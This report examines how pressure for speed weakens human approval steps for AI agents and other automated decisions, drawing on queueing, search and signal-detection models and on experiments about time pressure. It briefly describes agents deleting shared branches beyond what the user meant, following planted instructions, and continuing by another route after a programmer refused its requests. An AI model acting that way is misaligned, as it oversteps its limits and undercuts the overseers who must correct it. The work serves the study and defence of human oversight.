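# How pressure for speed erodes human approval of AI decisions

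## What an approval step is and how speed weakens it

An approval step is a point in an automated process where the system must wait for a person to approve an action before it takes effect. For example, a programmer decides whether an AI agent may run a command on their computer, an insurance doctor decides whether to accept software's recommendation to deny a claim, and a military officer decides whether to accept a target that software suggests. Organisations tend to present the approval step as the main reason to trust the software, and lawmakers have written human oversight into rules such as the EU's AI Act. But the same organisations often bought the software to act faster, and each wait for a person reduces the time saved.

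*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work within a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern it had built. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. When Claude Code is set to manual approval, it shows the user such a command and waits. The user can then supply information that the command leaves out, such as what they wanted, whose work is on those branches and whether anyone could restore it. Anthropic lists four ways an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may overreach while trying to help, misjudge how far an action's effects extend, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own.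 The approver can stop the command in all four cases without working out which one applies.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, place the pause outside the AI model, in the harness. This is the program that turns the model's output into actions, and it can hold an action back until someone answers. Whoever configures the harness therefore decides which actions reach a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent can edit files inside the user's project folders without a prompt, but it always needs the user's approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, because it could alter the file that sets its own permissions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The share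 of proposed actions that a system sends to a person is its escalation rate, which can be low even where an organisation describes a human as being in charge.

### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

In the strict sense, a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act without that person's approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase more widely, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. It traces the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions to the debate on autonomous weapons. A human "on the loop" watches the system act and can interrupt it. In review after the fact, the person inspects finished work and corrects what can still be corrected.

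These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop waits, while one with a person on the loop carries on. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical period, because a person can still prevent the harm. Later review is good enough for some actions, such as editing a file under version control, where a mistake takes a few minutes to undo, but it can't make a published password secret again.

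Programmers mix all of these approaches. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could give more than one answer, and the figures are self-reported rather than drawn from logs.

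### Three forms of erosion

Tempo is the rate at which an organisation decides and acts, especially relative to a rival or a target. When an organisation uses a system to raise its tempo, the approval step becomes the slowest part of that system, and the people who must approve notice this first. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that prompts defeat the purpose of the tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The approval step can then weaken in any of three ways.

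Rubber-stamping means approving requests without examining them closely enough to detect bad ones. About a fifth of the survey respondents said they approve requests by default, and one interviewee often approves them without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

Batching means approving many requests at once, without judging each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of agent systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. A user who approves "tidy up the repository" has then also approved a delete command that the agent has not yet written. Grouping does harm when one approval covers items that nobody looked at, but it can also help the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing a finished unit of work as a whole, because related changes may be easier to understand together.

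Removal means dropping the approval step through a setting, a standing rule or a change of procedure. Some coding agents have a mode, often called "YOLO mode", that allows every action without prompting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Without it, the users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A standing rule can remove more approvals than the user intended. Someone who tires of approving one harmless Python script and tells the agent always to allow Python has in effect approved any Python program the agent might write. For that reason, Anthropic suspends such broad rules when a user switches to its automatic checking mode.

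One form of weakening can lead to another, as when a person who has clicked yes all morning turns the prompts off. Removal shows up in a settings file or a written procedure, and batching shows up in a log with few approvals and many actions, but rubber-stamping produces the same log as careful review.

### Automation bias and two kinds of fatigue

Besides haste, people let bad requests through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, even when the output is wrong. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the reviewer approves the deletion because the agent proposed it, although the command plainly names the shared server. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine didn't flag a problem. For example, the reviewer never reads the deletion command because the interface,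 which marks risky commands in red, showed this one in black.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found both errors where decision aids were imperfect. It also found that complacency, meaning slack monitoring of the machine, sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A machine's good track record makes it worse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people facing a reliable system can rationally turn their attention elsewhere, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare failure.

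Automation bias can affect the first request of the day, whereas fatigue needs repetition. Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Approval fatigue is declining scrutiny of approval requests after many routine ones. A nurse can ignore an alarm and carry on with other work, but a programmer who ignores an approval request leaves the agent idle, and approving the request gets it working again. Evidence about alarms therefore helps explain how repetition affects attention, but is much less useful for explaining this pressure to approve.

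### What a meaningful approval requires

A person can approve meaningfully only with enough time to look, information that bears on the decision, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar set by asking what oversight is for. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer needs four things:

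- causal power, the ability to change what happens;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course and follow it through, which an exhausted or very bored person may lack;
- fitting intentions, which include actually wanting to reduce the risk.

The definition leaves out competence because competence works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to understand the situation and to use the available powers well. On this account, the first three conditions together also make someone morally responsible, so a reviewer who approves a request without time to understand it is not responsible for it in that sense, even if the log records their approval.

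Speed most directly reduces a reviewer's knowledge. A reviewer with only a few seconds cannot find out what a command will do, and if the option to override disappears within a moment, the reviewer loses causal power too. The time needed depends on the question. EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other task while they review.

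More time helps little if the user can't understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the prompt told the user too little. Prompts show commands, not their effects on files, and a user who approves a routine-looking line that runs a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that richer displays, such as a before-and-after comparison, accompany file edits and whole plans, while the far more common request to approve a single command usually shows only one raw line of text.

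People with formal authority to change a decision may not be free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers could formally change a classification, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead an overseer to stop overriding. When people can refuse freely, the system may still not comply. A programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The programmer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

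### Approval rate and catch rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate alone does little to show that users aren't reviewing the prompts, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 30. The approval rate, the share of all requests that the reviewer approves, is 97%. The catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer blocks, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

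| Reviewer | Dangerous requests blocked (of 10) | Harmless requests blocked (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger, overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Blocks only the wrong ones | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The rarer dangerous requests are, the less the approval rate can reveal about whether the reviewer catches them. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks. The approval rate is 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. If *p* is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point, and raising *f* from 2% to 3% lowers it by almost the same amount.

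*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate an overseer's sensitivity from their criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the overseeing, makes the same distinction. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells a flawed recommendation from a sound one. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting a recommendation. A count of rejections mixes the two together, so a reviewer who rejects twice as many requests after a scare may simply have lowered the criterion, and be no better at telling good requests from bad ones.

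A reviewer's own impression is not a reliable sign that a review worked. In the experiments of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often expressed high confidence after missing a hidden defect in an agent's work, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct that confidence. Review time is a somewhat better sign, since people who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, although reviews can also get shorter because the reviewer has gained experience.

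Telling the first two reviewers in the table apart requires knowing which requests were bad. A seeded test makes this possible by placing a known bad request among real ones. Anthropic ran one in which a single permission prompt, partway through a coding session, displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The experimenters recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed. Such a test measures the catch rate only for requests like the planted one, so a reviewer who would stop an obvious attempt to wipe a disk may still approve the deletion of the wrong branches.

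In an audit, someone with more time re-examines a sample of past decisions. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example, and lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as things to measure. Small audits can miss rare dangers. If the second reviewer in the table approved all 10 dangerous requests, a random tenth of the approvals would contain one of them on average, but about one time in three it would contain none. This is a reason to repeat audits, and Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends checking regularly that human oversight of AI agents remains effective.

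### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show what happens when requests arrive faster than a person can read them, but not how often they do. In laboratory experiments, each request has a known right answer, which workplace records usually lack, so researchers can measure how often reviewers catch bad requests. They can also vary the time allowed. However, participants seldom have much to lose, and few do the task long enough to get as used to it as someone who does it daily.

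Alarm records from hospitals and industry cover long periods of real work, but responding to alarms only partly resembles approving decisions. Usage data from coding agents record very large numbers of clicks and changed settings. They are strong evidence that people remove approval steps, but weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because nobody has labelled the requests as good or bad. Case reports from war, insurance and public administration can show that an approval step failed in a particular organisation and what pressures its staff faced. They can't show how often approval fails, because they usually come to light only after something has gone wrong. Trials of better designs are the most directly relevant to what an organisation should do, provided they measure the share of bad requests that reviewers catch as well as reviewers' speed and satisfaction.

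## What theory predicts when requests outpace the reviewer

Suppose a machine takes 60 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to review it, so review makes up 14% of the total time. If a faster machine prepares the same work in one minute and the reviewer's pace doesn't change, the total falls from 70 minutes to 11, and review makes up 91% of it. Halving the review time would then save 45% of the total instead of 7%, so a manager who wants more speed will start by trying to shorten the review.

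Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. In this example, even an instant machine would make the work only seven times as fast. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the law to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits GPT-5 to 3.6 times the expert's speed. Users would therefore have to skip the review to get most of the announced speedup.

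Software teams have already run into this limit. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, reports that her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team that ran short of human capacity for quality checks and moved almost all review to other AI agents. People on that team may review proposed code changes but don't have to. Neither account measures how many errors got through as a result.

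*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce expert time. This gap gives organisations an incentive to deploy work unverified, although an organisation that would lose enough from a single error still has a reason to pay for review.

### When requests arrive faster than reviews

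Suppose a group of agents sends one reviewer 150 requests an hour, and each review takes 30 seconds. The reviewer clears 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 240 requests are waiting, which is two hours' work. To keep up, the reviewer can cut each review to 24 seconds or approve some requests in batches, or the organisation can stop sending some requests to review. The organisation could also hire a second reviewer or slow the agents down, but either would reduce the saving it bought the system to make.

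Delays become long well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review with a standard formula for a queue in which requests arrive at random:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests fill, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. With 30-second reviews and *c* = 1, a reviewer who gets 60 requests an hour is busy half the time, and the average wait is 30 seconds. At 108 requests an hour the average wait is four and a half minutes, and at 114 it is nine and a half. At 120 it grows without limit, though a manager who sees that the reviewer is free for 5% of the hour at 114 might conclude that there is room for more requests.

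Errors that the reviewer misses can add to the same queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI assistance, it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later returns as a long repair. Even with repairs, the average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But tasks wait longer with AI if the team working by hand would be busy less than about three-quarters of the time, because a few long repairs delay everything behind them.

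When the volume of work grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, the share of work that anyone checks must fall. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. Together they check 60% of the output. If the output doubles and people check the same amount as before, the share drops to 40%.

An organisation must also decide what happens to a request that nobody has time to answer. Under *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, the system refuses an action if no operator can respond while the action is still reversible. A system that allows the action by default has an approval step only when the reviewer isn't busy. Limiting how many requests reach the reviewer protects the time for each review, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that the backlog still grows unless the organisation also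 limits what enters the queue.

Backlog calculations apply to insurance claims, or to many agents that share one reviewer. A programmer with a single agent never builds up a queue, but the agent sits idle while the programmer reviews its request.

### What a shorter review misses

Cutting a review from 30 seconds to 24 sounds harmless. Lijo uses a formula from search theory to estimate what such a cut costs. If a problem is there to find, and finding it takes *k* seconds on average, a reviewer who looks for *V* seconds finds it with probability

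1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

With *k* at 15 seconds, a 30-second review catches 86% of problems, a 24-second review catches 80%, and a five-second review catches 28%. Cutting the review from 30 seconds to 24 therefore raises the share missed by about half. Bartolucci and Vivo use a similar curve but add a floor for errors that no amount of looking would reveal.

They then work out how long a reviewer should look when each minute of review delays every task behind it. Suppose the reviewer can judge at a glance roughly how risky an item is. The best policy is to wave through every item whose risk is below

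π* = θ/(κ*K*)

where θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time causes, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky items more common, which lengthened the queue and moved the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would now pass, unexamined, an item with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, at a time when there are more such items. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the mechanism needs neither fatigue nor bias. A reviewer who weighs the costs correctly still checks less when the queue is long.

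Reviewers may give errors too little weight, because someone else often has to deal with them. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than 0.85% of the machine's drafts are wrong. If the reviewer cares about only 60 of those 600 minutes, the same formula gives a threshold of 10%.

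Trusting the machine too much has a similar effect. With the same numbers and a machine that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the work takes 33.5 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the extra errors. An organisation that measures only completion times would reward this worker. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When they were told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People may respond differently, because the AI reviewers were told the costs explicitly.

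### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer may approve a dangerous request because dangerous requests are rare. Signal detection theory explains this by distinguishing between sensitivity and criterion.

Imagine that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which can be placed on a scale. Harmless requests average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer blocks everything above some cut-off. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the share of harmless requests blocked, sensitivity is

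*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. Here *d*′ is 2 wherever the reviewer puts the cut-off. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the point where the impression is β times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one:

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false block)/(cost of a miss)

where *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous.

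| Share of requests that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, relative to a false block | Catch rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |

When dangerous requests become rare, the optimal catch rate falls from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer can still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones equally well. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the reviewer should return to the cut-off that catches 84%. But among 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, the reviewer would then block about 157 harmless requests to catch about eight dangerous ones. Every false block causes delay, so an organisation under pressure for speed pushes its reviewers towards approval. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes. By that definition,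 a reviewer who approves almost everything is over-relying only if the stakes call for more caution.

Psychologists have found this kind of shift in visual search, where people look for a target among distractors, and call it the low-prevalence effect. In several experiments, making targets rare raised the share people missed from about 10% to 30–40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing there" but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

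Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2–5% of searches. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets in data from millions of searches in a game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted only 27% of those, but 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

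The effect also appears in hospital work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the second session was part of a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to take care when they thought the patients were real.

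Researchers disagree about what causes the misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of them to haste: people get used to answering "no" quickly, and they correct the mistake if they have the chance. But in an earlier experiment, forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, so haste can't be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people during a long search task whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

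A third possibility is that people search less effectively for things they do not expect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary searches. People then found more of the real targets. The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the added ones, and eye tracking suggested that people had got better at looking towards the right features, with no change in their decision criterion. For approvals, this would mean that practice at spotting disk-wiping commands does little to help reviewers spot a command that deletes the wrong branches.

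It is uncertain how strongly this applies to approving an agent's actions. Reviewing a single command involves less searching and more judgement. When targets are rare and people classify items one at a time without learning whether they were right, they can start to count more things as targets, which is the opposite of the usual effect. Caruso and colleagues also found that the usual shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger when people got feedback after every trial. Reviewers of agents seldom learn straight away that an approval was a mistake, so laboratory miss rates may overstate the effect of rarity alone on them.

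### A reviewer who tires

The queueing models above treat a reviewer's skill as fixed. So does *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), an earlier model of escalation to people, which assumes perfect human work and leaves fatigue to future research. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets the reviewer's reliability fall with the number of requests already reviewed:

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

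Here *r*(*l*) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request after a load of *l* requests. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire, and *r*_min is the lowest value *r* can take, set at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th request. At the 50th, *r* is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer misses half of the dangerous requests. From the 65th onwards, they catch only one in five.

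Turan combined this reviewer with a guard, software that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it without asking, or if the reviewer is too tired to notice the danger. The test set was 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan labelled by hand and deliberately weighted towards hard cases.

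| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the system is safest when it escalates 64% of actions. It then lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% if it escalates every action. When Turan left reviewer fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy for the same guard was to escalate almost everything.

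These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, although experiments have found that people's catch rates fall during a session. Any curve that falls steeply enough can make full escalation worse than partial escalation, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers tire that fast. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of 125 actions. Two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking, whereas most requests in everyday use are harmless. The labels are also open to dispute, because when Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

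Turan's argument for asking people less often also depends on how well the guard can recognise safe actions. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of dangers, so a guard that chose at random which actions to escalate would always do better by escalating more. Leaving out a request helps only if it is safer than the rest. In a session long enough to exhaust the reviewer, the formula implies that leaving out an early request reduces the total danger let through if that request is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as those that come after it.

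Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which a model learns which cases to leave to a human expert. Most of that work assumes the expert's performance never changes. A method called FALCON (2026) instead models the expert's fatigue with curves based on psychological research. Another, DeCCaF (2024), keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can take, and gives more weight to more serious mistakes. Both methods ration human attention. An attacker can exploit the limits of that attention by deliberately overloading the reviewer.

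### The irony of automation

A reviewer can recover from tiredness overnight but needs longer to rebuild lost skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Automating the routine work turns the operator into a supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes skill and a feel for the current state of the system, which the operator used to get from doing the routine work. The better the automation, the less practice the operator has had when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* notes that later research found a related problem where people who work with highly automated systems fall "out of the loop" and find it harder to understand what the system is doing.

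Under the formulas above, if a reviewer loses so much practice that finding a problem takes 30 seconds on average instead of 15, a 30-second review would catch 63% of problems instead of 86%. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold would also double, because each minute of checking would achieve half as much, so the reviewer would have reason to check fewer requests.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also described feeling distant from the code they had to review. Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work they would have learned it from. Experts can be in a similar position outside their usual field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent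 to write in an unfamiliar language.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into several kinds of automation and AI use, and much of the evidence on agents is recent. The evidence supports the concern that people lose skills they no longer practise, but it does not show how quickly someone who approves an agent's commands all day gets worse at reviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers often train AI models on human feedback, so if that feedback includes careless approvals, the next model may learn to repeat actions that the reviewer should have stopped.

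## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on machine advice

Lijo's search formula implies that a reviewer with less time will miss more problems. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested something close to this by giving people machine advice and varying how long they have to decide. In many of these experiments, a person answers a question alone, sees the machine's answer and then answers again, so the researchers can tell what the advice changed. People who approve an AI agent's actions seldom work out their own answer first, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

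### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the machine's advice and *F* is the person's final estimate. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A pathologist who ignored the software would score 0, one who copied it would score 1, and one who moved away from its figure would score below 0.

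A high weight is not in itself a fault. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the machine's answer, or how often they accept it when it is wrong. Only this last measure bears directly on the catch rate.

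### Matching faces after a short look

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then had unlimited time to answer. Next, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again without another look at the faces. The system was right on 92.3% of the 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants so.

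The advice helped most when people had the least time. It raised their accuracy from about 63% to 78% after a 2-second look, and from about 68% to 80% after a 10-second look. People changed their verdict on 17.7% of pairs at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds. The higher rate at 2 seconds need not mean that they deferred more readily, because, as Hua and colleagues point out, people who have had only a glimpse make more mistakes and so disagree with an accurate system more often. The averages fit that explanation fairly well, since first answers were wrong about 15% more often at 2 seconds than at 10, and people changed their verdict 20% more often.

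Even with advice, people's average accuracy stayed more than 12 points below the system's. They accepted some of its mistakes and overruled it when it was right.

Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more of the system's mistakes under pressure. On pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 31% with 10 seconds of viewing time and by 44% with 2 seconds. This difference fits the prediction but was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier version with a different set of faces, the researchers found the same pattern but no significant effects, despite a large sample, possibly because people did so well alone that the advice had little to add.

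People switched far more often when they were unsure of their first answer. Those who called it a guess switched to the system's verdict on 30% of pairs where the verdict was right and 33% where it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. With the faces gone, participants could not check the verdict, whereas someone who approves a command can usually look at it again if there is time.

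### Experts with a deadline

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an AI model. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The model was real, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

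The percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong estimate in 29 of these cases and made a correct one wrong in the other 38.

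Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. The experts' failure rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher, because the AI was right for many of those estimates.

Half of the 38 harmful reversals happened under the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more common. But it did increase the experts' reliance on the advice. Their average weight of advice, measured with a version that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. They do not seem to have felt less confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper on the same task, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

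This version of the measure ignores the direction in which people move. An expert who goes from 20% to 15% when the AI's figure is 40% scores about 0.17, despite having moved away from the advice. Two estimates made two weeks apart would also differ somewhat even without advice. However, a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

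Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. In the harmful reversals, the final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), adds that in these cases the experts moved further towards the wrong advice under the countdown. But each average error comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance.

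*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a working deadline. In its experiment, 40 experienced freelance developers were given either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and used a language model to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that AI saved. If a job takes 120 steps with AI and would have taken 200 without it, the score is 0.4.

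The average score was 0.45 under the one-hour limit and 0.31 under the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. The one-hour group also rejected the AI's output less often.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that deadlines increase reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that effect from earlier research and used it to test whether their new score worked. Several older measures, including the share of code that came from AI, showed no significant difference. The experiment also did not measure whether hurried developers accepted more faulty code.

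Neither experiment varied the workload that professionals face in their own jobs. Rosbach and colleagues note that a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can hurry through the easy specimens to spend longer on a difficult one, which the countdown did not allow.

### When more mistakes get through

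Two experiments with members of the public found that people accepted more bad advice under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw timers showing a recommended but unenforced time of one minute per alien.

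Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, those without timers accepted 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, while those with timers accepted 59%. The increase was smaller among people who had to answer before seeing the advice. About half of the recommendations counted as bad were second-best medicines that would still have treated the alien, so some of the increase may reflect a reasonable decision to settle for a valid answer.

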